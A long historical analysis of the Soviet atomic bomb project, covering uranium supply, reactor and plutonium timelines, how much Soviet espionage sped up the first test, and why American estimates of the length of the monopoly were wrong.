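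Groves, who chaired the Trust, wanted to mine the best ore as fast as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he described the Trust's aim as exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. The committee, which supervised the Trust, approved this policy, at least until a wider international arrangement could replace it.

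Historians often say that the Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts it that way. The figure comes from a letter of 3 December 1945, and what Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, actually claimed was narrower. The members of the Trust controlled 97 percent of the *output* of the countries that were then producing uranium. They controlled a smaller share of the ore still in the ground:

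| Type of uranium supply | Share under the Trust's control | Where the rest was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could be developed early | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost was no object | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves knew that the Soviet Union had uranium, but he thought the ore was too poor to matter. He wrote that it would probably stay out of reach unless the Soviets completely disregarded the cost of production. When the committee discussed his letter, it noted that using such ore would require a revolution in extraction technique. Groves added that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

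Gordin concludes that the American hold on uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project. Because the Soviets could not buy concentrated ore, they had to find deposits, open mines in remote mountains, and build plants to process rock that contained very little uranium, all before their physicists could test a reactor. It is hard to say how much of the delay the Trust caused. Even if nobody had signed a contract with the Congo mine's owners, Belgium is unlikely to have sold Stalin uranium after Hiroshima against American wishes, so some of the delay came from where the rich ore was located.

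### German stocks and eastern European mines

The Soviet Union first eased its uranium shortage with material from Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to inspect what remained of the German nuclear project and found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. The Germans had taken some of this from occupied Belgium, and that part had probably come from the Congo, the source that the Trust was working to close off. By the end of 1945 the compounds were in the Soviet Union, where a plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, turned them into fuel for Kurchatov's experimental reactor.

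Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. By the time he signed it, the Soviet Union had already found roughly that much in Germany, though as compounds rather than pure metal. Ord reports that Kurchatov later said the German uranium had allowed the first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier.

A captured stock of uranium could fuel one small reactor but not an industry, so the Soviet Union turned to its new sphere of influence for the rest. Of the three sources of uranium known at the end of 1943, Groves controlled those in the Congo and Canada. The third was Jáchymov, a mining town in northwestern Czechoslovakia. According to the Historical Association, a British society, the Red Army occupied the mines there in August 1945. The Soviet zone of Germany, across the border, also had uranium. The Soviet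 government signed agreements to mine in both countries and in Bulgaria and Poland, and in 1946 these sources supplied about 60 tons.

Chirkov's mines in Central Asia grew at the same time. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) traces the Soviet nuclear project back to a radium mine found there at the end of the nineteenth century, and radium occurs in uranium ore. But nobody had surveyed the uranium deposits thoroughly, and the ore was as poor as Groves thought. In 1947 the mining enterprise, Combine No. 6, had to process about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. Its mining districts lay up to 450 kilometers from its head office in Leninabad, Tajikistan. By the beginning of 1950 it employed more than 18,000 people.

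Shamberg's figures show how fast the supply grew (metric tons of uranium, with totals and shares calculated from them):

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Total | Share from eastern Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 1,881 | 86% |

The Soviet Union got about 2,000 tons of uranium between 1947 and 1949, about 50 percent more than the Trust's Congo contract covered. The two sources are not quite comparable, because the eastern European figures include some uranium that would have been lost when the ore was processed.

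Groves was right that Soviet ore would be expensive, but he wrongly treated the expense as a barrier. More importantly, his letter omitted eastern Europe, which supplied most of the uranium. He listed China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as unexplored regions where new deposits might turn up. In any case, as Ord points out, low-grade uranium ore is too common for anyone to control for long.

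### The first reactor

Kurchatov needed pure uranium metal. Soviet chemists made their first ingot, weighing just over a kilogram, in December 1944, but industrial production took until 1946. Russian specialists later boasted that they had solved the problem in six months, from June to November of that year, while the Americans had needed 23.

The comparison leaves out how much help the Soviets had. Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist, worked at the Elektrostal plant, and the Soviet government gave him its highest civilian honor for helping to produce uranium metal. Lowenhaupt notes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article for the CIA, that the Germans had already made and cast the metal during the war.

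Riehl was one of about 200 German specialists who came after the war. By the end of 1948 there were about 300. Shamberg says they accepted contracts. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* says some came voluntarily and others involuntarily, to fill a shortage of Soviet scientists and facilities. The Soviet authorities kept them away from the design of the bomb.

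The extent of the German contribution is still disputed. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, recalls that Americans in the 1950s gave the Germans most of the credit. He is quoted in The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2019) as saying that the Soviets could have built the bomb without them but would have taken longer. Oleynikov worked at a Russian nuclear weapons center and might be expected to play down foreign help, but the timing of the work supports him.

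A project's *critical path* is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date, and only time saved on those tasks can bring that date forward. In 1946 a shortage of uranium metal was holding up the reactor, so Riehl's work could speed up the whole program. Many of the other Germans worked at two institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, mainly on separating uranium isotopes. That work could not bring forward the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium.

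The reactor also needed very pure graphite. To make it, the Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its methods and replace all its equipment. It began production in August 1945. On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started the reactor, known as F-1, in Moscow. It contained 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite. It achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Europe, and Stalin ordered complete secrecy.

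In December 1945 the Special Committee had also set up a second laboratory, in case uranium stayed scarce, to develop heavy-water reactors, which need only a tenth to a fifteenth as much uranium. The first experimental reactor was ready in April 1949, too late to matter for the first bomb.

### Plutonium in the Urals

Engineers started designing a reactor to produce plutonium in March 1946, nine months before F-1 showed that a Soviet reactor would work. In September the government decided to build the plutonium complex, Combine No. 817, in the southern Urals. It consisted of the reactor, a chemical plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and a plant to turn the plutonium into metal parts for a bomb. A closed city, Chelyabinsk-40, housed the staff. In 1947 and 1948 about 45,000 people worked on the construction, most of them prisoners. Vannikov and Kurchatov lived near the site for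 more than a year while the reactor was installed and started up.

Lobner's chronology of Kurchatov's institute dates the production reactor's first chain reaction to 10 June 1948. The reactor reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June, but then kept breaking down. According to the Nuclear Museum, it did not work satisfactorily until the autumn. The operators had to shut it down again in January 1949 and could not restart it until late March.

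The chemical plant began work at the end of 1948. It recovered only 100 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, less than half of what Hanford achieved. At that yield, the six kilograms of plutonium in a Nagasaki-type bomb required 60 tons of uranium. By Shamberg's figures, processing that much uranium would have taken about 700 tons of nitric acid.

The plant delivered its first plutonium solution in February 1949. The chemists made 8.7 grams of plutonium metal in April, and the third plant finished the two plutonium hemispheres for the bomb in early August.

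### A target missed by twenty months

In April 1946 the government created a separate design bureau for the bomb, KB-11, under Khariton and an industrial manager, Pavel Zernov. Stalin wanted it close to Moscow but no closer than 400 kilometers, and the government chose Sarov, a small town with a famous monastery. It then removed the town from maps. Even in secret decrees, officials called the bomb a "rocket engine", plutonium "heavy fuel" and the explosives "diesel fuel".

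A decree of 21 June 1946 required the bureau to design the main parts by July 1947 and to have experimental models of a plutonium bomb and a uranium bomb ready by September 1947. But Sarov had hardly any usable buildings, and its laboratories started work only in the spring of 1947. For the first bomb, the designers used the American plutonium design, which Soviet spies had supplied.

Holloway notes that the test on 29 August 1949 came twenty months after the government's target date, which puts the target around the beginning of 1948. The plan was never realistic. In June 1946 the country had no reactor, and the decision to build the plutonium complex was still three months away. That left about fifteen months to build the complex, make the plutonium and test a bomb. When the target date passed, the production reactor was still five months from its first chain reaction, and trouble running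 it took up much of the next year.

The bomb exploded at a test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, two months after the test.

### What money and coercion could speed up

The program's cost in rubles would not mean much, since the state set prices and prisoners did a large part of the building. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a secret network of camps built for the project, whose inmates included Soviet soldiers and civilians returning from German captivity. At the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals, where 7,000 prisoners worked, a man who exceeded his daily quota by enough could have the day counted as three days of his sentence. Crews there did most of the early work by hand and lived about 150 to a barracks.

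Gordin argues that Stalin's power over the economy explains why Groves was wrong. Groves had correctly identified the Soviets' main obstacles, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, but Stalin could overcome them by imposing hardship on a poor population without facing unrest. In Gordin's view, the physics was the only part of the job that terror could not speed up. A comparison with the Manhattan Project supports much of this, though it suggests that pressure could not speed up some other parts of the job either.

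| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 49 months |
| First production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 months |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months |

The Soviet Union was about 49 months behind the United States both when it achieved its first chain reaction and when it tested its first bomb. Nearly all of the nominal American lead was therefore in place by the end of 1946. Part of it came from the war years, when Kurchatov had few people and little money. Much of the rest came from the sixteen months after Hiroshima that the Soviets took to assemble enough pure uranium and graphite for one experimental reactor.

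The Soviets went from their first chain reaction to starting their production reactor about four months faster than the Americans had. Money and forced labor could speed up this kind of work. The same was true of mining, which needed more prospectors, shafts and men, and the number of workers rose from 565 to over 18,000 in less than five years. The Soviets also knew from the start that the method worked, so forced labor does not explain all of the four-month gain.

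They lost those months again once the reactor was running. Holloway's dates allow a rough estimate of the delay from breakdowns. The plutonium for the third bomb was ready 57 days after the plutonium for the second. If each bomb took six kilograms, the complex was then producing about 105 grams a day, and at that rate it would have made enough for the first bomb in two months. The first bomb's plutonium hemispheres were actually finished fourteen months after the reactor started. Some of that time was unavoidable, because the used fuel had to cool and pass through two plants that had never operated before, but breakdowns and repairs probably took up much of it.

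Beria tried to hurry the enrichment plant with threats. Its first section was a line of more than 6,000 diffusion machines that all had to run without interruption. The machines broke down, the uranium gas decomposed inside them, and almost no enriched gas reached the far end. Kikoin, who was in charge of the science, invited some of the German specialists to see the plant. They spent a couple of days there, said its scale astonished them, and had no solution.

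Beria then came and gave the staff three months. After that, he said, they should "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread for prison. Fear may have made everyone work harder, but the leading chemists he also called in found out what was wrong with the machines. On their advice, the staff replaced some of the machinery, installed new motors and built a unit to supply dry air. This got the plant working, but it could raise the share of uranium-235 only to 75 percent, and a bomb needed 94. A separate electromagnetic plant had to finish the enrichment, and the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb with enriched uranium until 1951.

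The plutonium reactor also limited how fast the Soviet Union could build bombs. Once it was running steadily, it produced enough plutonium for one bomb about every two months, and threatening the operators would not have increased its output. More money could pay for another reactor, and the Soviet Union completed its second in 1950.

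## How much time did espionage save?

Soviet spies probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by about a year. Most published estimates lie between one and two years, though they differ on which secrets mattered. The reactor reports that reached Moscow in 1943 probably saved more time than the best-known secret, the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied. The reports showed Kurchatov how to make plutonium, and the supply of plutonium set the date of the Soviet test. Having the bomb design early could not speed up plutonium production.

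### The main spies

Ord lists the people who passed the most important information:

| Spy | Position | What the spy passed | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report | September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British program, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | British research; possibly the reports on reactors and plutonium; a very detailed account of the implosion bomb | From 1941; March 1943; October 1945 |
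| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium | October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive charges and the initiator | September 1945 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Documents and samples of two isotopes of uranium | Between 1943 and 1945 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the initiator | Probably 1945 |

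Some of these entries are uncertain. Ord puts a question mark beside Fuchs's name for the March 1943 reports. He also dates Moscow's first knowledge of implosion to March 1945, five months after Hall described it, so Hall's material may have been slow to reach Moscow. The list also includes a physicist code-named "Perseus", who supposedly supplied 237 summaries of American research papers in 1943 but may never have existed as a single person.

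Fuchs was a German communist who had settled in England. By Shamberg's account, he went to the Soviet embassy in London after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and offered his help, because he thought it intolerable to keep such work secret from an ally. He refused payment. Soviet intelligence praised his theoretical calculations in a January 1944 report, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, seven months before he reached Los Alamos. In 1946 he returned to Britain to head the theoretical department at Harwell, the British atomic research center, and he kept passing documents until 1949. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1950. In 1951, a congressional committee under Senator McMahon published *Soviet Atomic Espionage*. According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, the committee considered Fuchs by far the most damaging of the spies.

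The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) describes a spy named Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for seventy years. Yet AFSA (1950), the armed forces' codebreaking agency, stated a year after Fuchs was identified that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring. It dated Fuchs's identification to August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. An associate claimed that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb, but the two historians who identified him were still waiting for the US government to release files on his work.

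The discovery of another spy need not raise the estimate of the time saved. Historians have Kurchatov's written reports on the intelligence he saw, so they already know a good deal about what arrived, even when they don't know who sent it. In 1944 Kurchatov put his latest batch of documents at about 3,000 pages. Having several sources was also useful in itself, because Kurchatov worried that the material might be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet science, and separate descriptions of the same device would have been hard to fake.

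### Learning that a bomb was feasible

The British conclusion that a bomb could be built reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, at about the time American scientists received it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that nothing came of it at the time because German armies were advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was of no use against them. Beria also thought the information from his Cambridge-educated spies was so good that it might be a trap. Kurchatov did not see the report until about November 1942, more than a year later. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

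Soviet physicists had come close to the same answer without spies. In 1941 Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the figure the MAUD Committee also reached. They used a method that Rudolf Peierls, one of the founders of the British project, had published openly in 1940. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it.

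Spies told Moscow that a bomb was possible nearly four years before Hiroshima, but this got Kurchatov a laboratory and not much more. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project by the eve of the Trinity test and still felt no urgency. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people, including support staff. Hiroshima changed Stalin's mind three months later, but it also showed every other government that the bomb worked.

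### Learning which routes worked

Soviet physicists knew by 1940 that graphite slowed neutrons well, but they mistakenly considered only reactors in which the uranium and graphite were evenly mixed. Such a reactor needs enriched uranium. If every reactor had needed it, the Soviet Union would have had to build an enrichment plant before it could start a reactor.

In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from espionage that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. This made them reconsider the reactor's layout, and Ord says they almost immediately thought of placing lumps of uranium in a lattice. At about the same time, they learned that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where these ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in seminars, and they worked out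 the details themselves.

It is hard to say how long the Soviet physicists would have taken to find the lattice on their own. Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard found it within weeks in 1939, once they saw that an even mixture was inefficient. The Germans didn't try a lattice until February 1945. The Soviet physicists could evidently work it out, since they did so as soon as they knew there was something to find, but by then they had believed for three years that natural uranium would not work.

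Even without espionage, the public Smyth Report would have corrected the Soviets' choice of route by August 1945. Espionage therefore gave them a head start of at most 29 months on that choice. The Soviets already knew much of what was in the report, so they used it mainly to confirm what their spies had told them.

One sentence in the Smyth Report may have been new to the Soviets. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and as they build up inside a reactor they can stop the chain reaction, an effect known as poisoning. The report's first edition, of which the army printed about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen effect of this kind had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The sentence was missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945. Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data that the Russian translators included it word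 for word, although they said they were using the Princeton edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that someone in the Soviet Union had screened the report in great detail.

The translators may have had an easier way to find the sentence, since a reader of Wellerstein's blog who compared several copies found it in the British edition of 1945 as well. Either way, Soviet engineers could learn about poisoning roughly two years before they started their own production reactor. If they had built the reactor without allowing for poisoning, they might have had to modify it before it could make plutonium in quantity.

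A country that knew which method worked still had most of the work to do. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that other countries found the Smyth Report useful for teaching, but had to fill in the details themselves. Soviet engineers knew from the report that diffusion had worked for the Americans, but their own diffusion plant still ran into trouble.

### Copying the American bomb

In 1992 Khariton publicly admitted that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. Former intelligence officers had been claiming that they, rather than the physicists, were its true fathers. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects that claim but says that Fuchs and Soviet intelligence supplied a fairly detailed description of the American bomb in the second half of 1945. It argues that, given the tension with the United States, using anything other than a tested design would have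 been "simply flippant".

They also had personal reasons for caution. Veterans of the project remembered hearing that Beria had a list of the participants, ranked by importance. Those at the top would get the highest decorations if the test succeeded and be shot if it failed, in which case the next group would get 25 years in prison. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy. Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides did not trust Soviet scientists to produce their own workable design.

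A copy was also easier for Beria to check. Right after the explosion, before calling Stalin, he telephoned a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 and asked whether this one looked the same.

Copying the bomb still required a lot of original work. The designers had to confirm by experiment and calculation that the documents were genuine. They also had to determine the mass of the plutonium charge by experiment, which took until July 1948, and Shamberg says they had no information about how to detonate the charge. Secrecy used up some of the time that espionage had saved, because only a handful of people knew that an American design existed. The others received general instructions from Khariton and had to justify each technical choice themselves. Many learned only in the 1990s that they had been reconstructing someone else's bomb.

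Meanwhile, a few Soviet scientists were working on their own design. Experiments on it began in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues reported that calculations and tests showed it was better than the American one. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy the American bomb had slowed this work. The Soviet Union tested the new design on 24 September 1951.

Khariton and Smirnov described RDS-2 as nearly half the weight of the American copy and twice as powerful. Other published figures show a somewhat smaller improvement. Cliffipedia's *RDS 2* gives its weight as about 3,200 kilograms, around 30 percent less than the American original. *Joe 2/RDS-2* puts its yield at 38.3 kilotons, compared with 22 for the first Soviet bomb, an increase of about three quarters. Shamberg says the fuel was enriched uranium, while Cliffipedia lists the bomb as a plutonium device.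 If Shamberg is right, some of the extra power may have come from the material rather than the design.

Even on the lower figures it was a substantial improvement, and it shows that by 1951 Soviet scientists could design a good bomb. It is weaker evidence of what they could have done in 1945, because by the time they started experiments on their own design, they had been studying the American one for more than two years and had the large advantage of knowing that implosion worked.

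### One year or two?

American officials began estimating the damage soon after Fuchs's conviction. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reports that in November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and said Fuchs had known "all about it".

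Later American estimates are similar. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates that all the spies together saved about two years. Ord says one to two years is a common figure and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the higher one. Rhodes bases his estimate mainly on the Soviet Union having learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

Russian estimates tend to be lower. A Russian article in the online archive Libmonster says many competent scientists put the gain at a year at most. Shamberg cites several publications for the estimate that using the American design saved a year. Holloway gives no figure in the interview, but he thinks the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

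Most of these people had a stake in the answer, since Soviet physicists and intelligence officers each wanted credit for the bomb. In May 1994 the Russian foreign intelligence service said that scientists had made the decisive contribution to the Soviet bomb and that its own work had played a subsidiary part. That statement deserves extra weight because it went against the service's interests.

The sources also disagree about which information saved the time, even though their estimates are similar. Rhodes emphasizes early knowledge of plutonium, whereas Dean and the publications Shamberg cites emphasize knowledge of the bomb itself. Adding the two savings together would be a mistake, because bomb design and plutonium production went on at the same time.

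### What was holding up the test?

By January 1949 the designers had solved all the problems with the first bomb's design. The plutonium hemispheres were not finished until early August, seven months later. If the designers had been six months slower, they might still have been ready when the plutonium arrived.

This gives a simple way to estimate the delay. Let *P* be the number of months by which the plutonium would have been late without espionage, and *D* the number of months by which the design would have been late. The delay to the test is then:

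delay = the larger of *P* and (*D* − 7)

If copying the design saved a year (*D* = 12) and espionage did nothing to speed up plutonium production (*P* = 0), the test would have been only five months late.

The designers spent the seven months on an extensive program of tests, so that time was not entirely spare. If the tests needed all seven months, a design that was a year late would have delayed the bomb by the full year. But the designers had little reason to finish sooner, because they had no plutonium to put in the bomb, and they could probably have shortened the testing if they had to. Losing a year on the design would probably have delayed the bomb by between five and twelve months.

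Britain's experience shows that knowing how to build the bomb did not remove the need for plants and money. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs was at Harwell for three years after the war, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain gave its program far less priority than Stalin gave his, so the comparison is only a rough one.

Learning that reactor plutonium needs implosion could have helped the Soviets more than the detailed drawings. The Smyth Report left this out. Without spies, Soviet designers might have planned a plutonium gun and discovered that it would not work only when they had plutonium to measure. The Americans took about a year to get from that discovery to a working implosion bomb, even though they had already begun to study implosion.

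Still, the Soviet Union was well placed to notice the danger. The stray neutrons from plutonium-240 come from nuclei that split without being hit by a neutron. Two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered this spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, and Flerov worked in Kurchatov's laboratory. The experimental reactor could probably have given him small samples of plutonium to measure well before the production reactor had made enough for a bomb.

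### An illustrative timeline without the spies

The timeline below only illustrates how the factors combine. It assumes that Hiroshima and the Smyth Report happen as they did and that the Soviet Union still captures the German uranium, which it would have wanted for an enriched-uranium bomb anyway. It also assumes that the first reactor starts nine months late and that designing the bomb takes a year longer.

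| Step | With espionage (actual) | Without espionage (illustrative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet physicists learn that natural-uranium reactors work and make plutonium | March 1943 | August 1945 |
| First experimental reactor | December 1946 | September 1947 |
| First production reactor | June 1948 | March 1949 |
| Bomb design ready | January 1949 | January 1950 |
| Plutonium for the first bomb ready | August 1949 | May 1950 |
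| First test | August 1949 | May 1950 |

The nine months are a guess, but there are reasons to choose a figure well below 29. With or without espionage, the shortage of uranium metal would have kept Kurchatov from starting a reactor much before the end of 1946, so most of the head start was of little use to him. Graphite is the main reason to expect some delay. The Moscow Electrode Plant was already producing it in August 1945, but without the 1943 reports, nobody would have had much reason to order any until the Smyth Report came out. After Hiroshima the project had the money and authority to hurry, so it might have made up part of the lost time.

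In this timeline the test comes nine months late, entirely because of the reactor. The design takes a year longer but is still ready four months before the plutonium. If it took two years longer, it would be ready in January 1951, and the test would be 17 months late.

A two-year delay requires stronger assumptions. Either the first reactor would have had to wait until the end of 1948, more than three years after the Smyth Report explained how to build one, or the bomb design would have had to be 31 months late. The second is easier to believe, since it would put the test in August 1951, a month before the Soviet Union actually tested its own design. But by then Soviet designers already had a working bomb, so they had less reason to hurry than they would have without one.

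## How long did Americans expect the monopoly to last?

By 1948 the official American view was that the monopoly would probably last until mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) recounts that the CIA was still giving that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Some policymakers expected the monopoly to last far longer. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need twenty years to build a bomb, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) reports that Truman did not think they would ever build one.

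### The forecasts

Gordin collected most of the forecasts in the table. Houghton adds those of the chemist Irving Langmuir and of a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck. The last two columns show the date each forecast implied and how it compares with the actual test on 29 August 1949.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Implied date | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
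| June 1945 | Franck committee | At most three or four years | June 1948 to June 1949 | 2 to 14 months too early |
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort; seven to ten at a peacetime pace | About 1955 | 6 years too late |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" the effort was | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years too late |
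| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to the House | Perhaps six years | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Langmuir, to the Senate | Three years | Late 1948 | 9 months too early |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy, more likely 20 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps two years | Late 1947 | 20 months too early |
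| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Five years | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Cannot be scored |
| May 1948 | The physicist Arthur Compton, to a reporter | At least four years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 to 1970 or later | 3 to 20 years or more too late |
| September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | Mid-1950; mid-1953 | 10 months; nearly 4 years too late |

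The Franck committee, Langmuir and Vandenberg all expected the monopoly to end sooner than it did, although Gordin says that even the lower estimates were too long. His claim is true of Szilard's estimate and of Bethe and Seitz's. The committee's outer date, June 1949, was less than three months too early, and it made the forecast five weeks before anyone had exploded a bomb. Vandenberg, a Republican on whom Truman relied for support in foreign policy, first estimated two years but by April 1946 was allowing up to five.

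### Why the best-informed people guessed late

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates for the end of the monopoly. Groves knew more about the bomb program than anyone else, and his estimates were among the worst. One of his secrets was how much of the world's uranium he controlled, which most outsiders could not take into account. This knowledge misled him because he did not expect the Soviets to mine poor ore regardless of cost.

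He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and what American businessmen told him in May and June 1945 encouraged it (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). An official of DuPont, the company that built Hanford, recalled that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death", and thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a Hanford of their own.

Other industrialists gave shorter estimates. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought a plutonium plant would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse, George Bucher, estimated at least three years for an electromagnetic plant if captured Germans helped. James Rafferty of Union Carbide gave the longest of these estimates, at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, including five just to develop the barriers.

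A country needs only one of these plants to get fissile material, so the date of its first bomb depends on the quickest route. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which did not require a diffusion plant, and Carpenter's estimate for that route was nearly exact. Groves, though, seems to have been more impressed by the difficulty of diffusion. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints at the end of the war. He pointed out that the diffusion plant alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and that the Oak Ridge blueprints together would weigh more than 230 tons.

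Many officials also had a low opinion of Soviet science. The physicist Herbert York, quoted in Houghton's earlier study, remembered a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle a bomb into America in a suitcase because they had yet to perfect the suitcase. Physicists who had worked with Soviet colleagues in Europe before the war knew that Soviet science was stronger than this. But many of those who warned of an early Soviet bomb also campaigned for international control, and Houghton thinks they lost their influence with the government as a result. Officials had some reason to be suspicious of the warnings, since a short monopoly strengthened the case for international control.

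The link between secrecy and late forecasts rests on only a few people, and they differed in other ways. Groves was an engineer who had run the plants, so he naturally thought they were the hard part. Szilard and Bethe were also insiders, but they gave much shorter estimates. Compton's minimum was four years, the same figure that the journalist William Laurence gave in 1948.

Gordin adds that the armed services preferred dates for the first Soviet bomb that suited their budgets. The air force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favored an early date, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favored a late one. But their estimates were not always far apart. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford report in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that in 1947 naval intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date, only a year later than the earliest date in the CIA's estimate that December. By July 1949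 an interagency estimate issued by air force intelligence also gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The United States could not check these guesses inside the Soviet Union because it had no agents there. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to return by parachute, but the Soviets caught and shot almost all of them immediately. Soviet public statements did not help either. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret.

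The forecasters also made no allowance for Soviet espionage. Groves knew more than most about the spies in his project, yet Gordin finds no sign that he considered them in his forecasts. In July 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA's analysts still believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. If espionage saved the Soviets about a year, it explains all of the error in the CIA's earliest date but only about a quarter of the error in its most probable date.

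### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts who tracked the Soviet bomb program worked in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. Many were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published research, but Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they tried to infer progress from how much uranium the Soviets could get.

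In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its compounds, and there was no other use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of calcium going to Elektrostal, where Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal for the Soviet reactor. According to Steury, the monthly shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

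On 1 June 1947 the analysts reported that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but that the Soviets did not have enough uranium ore to support them. They estimated the reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium. Soviet and eastern European mines produced nearly that much by the end of 1949, and almost as much again in 1950. The analysts had trusted prewar geological surveys over their own source inside the factory.

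The same report contained a very good forecasting method. It said the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor like Fermi's of December 1942, and that if they now moved as fast as the Americans had, their first bomb could come no earlier than January 1950. The American program had taken 31 and a half months from Fermi's reactor to the Trinity test, and adding that to June 1947 gives the middle of January 1950. But the Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Counting from that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the first Soviet test.

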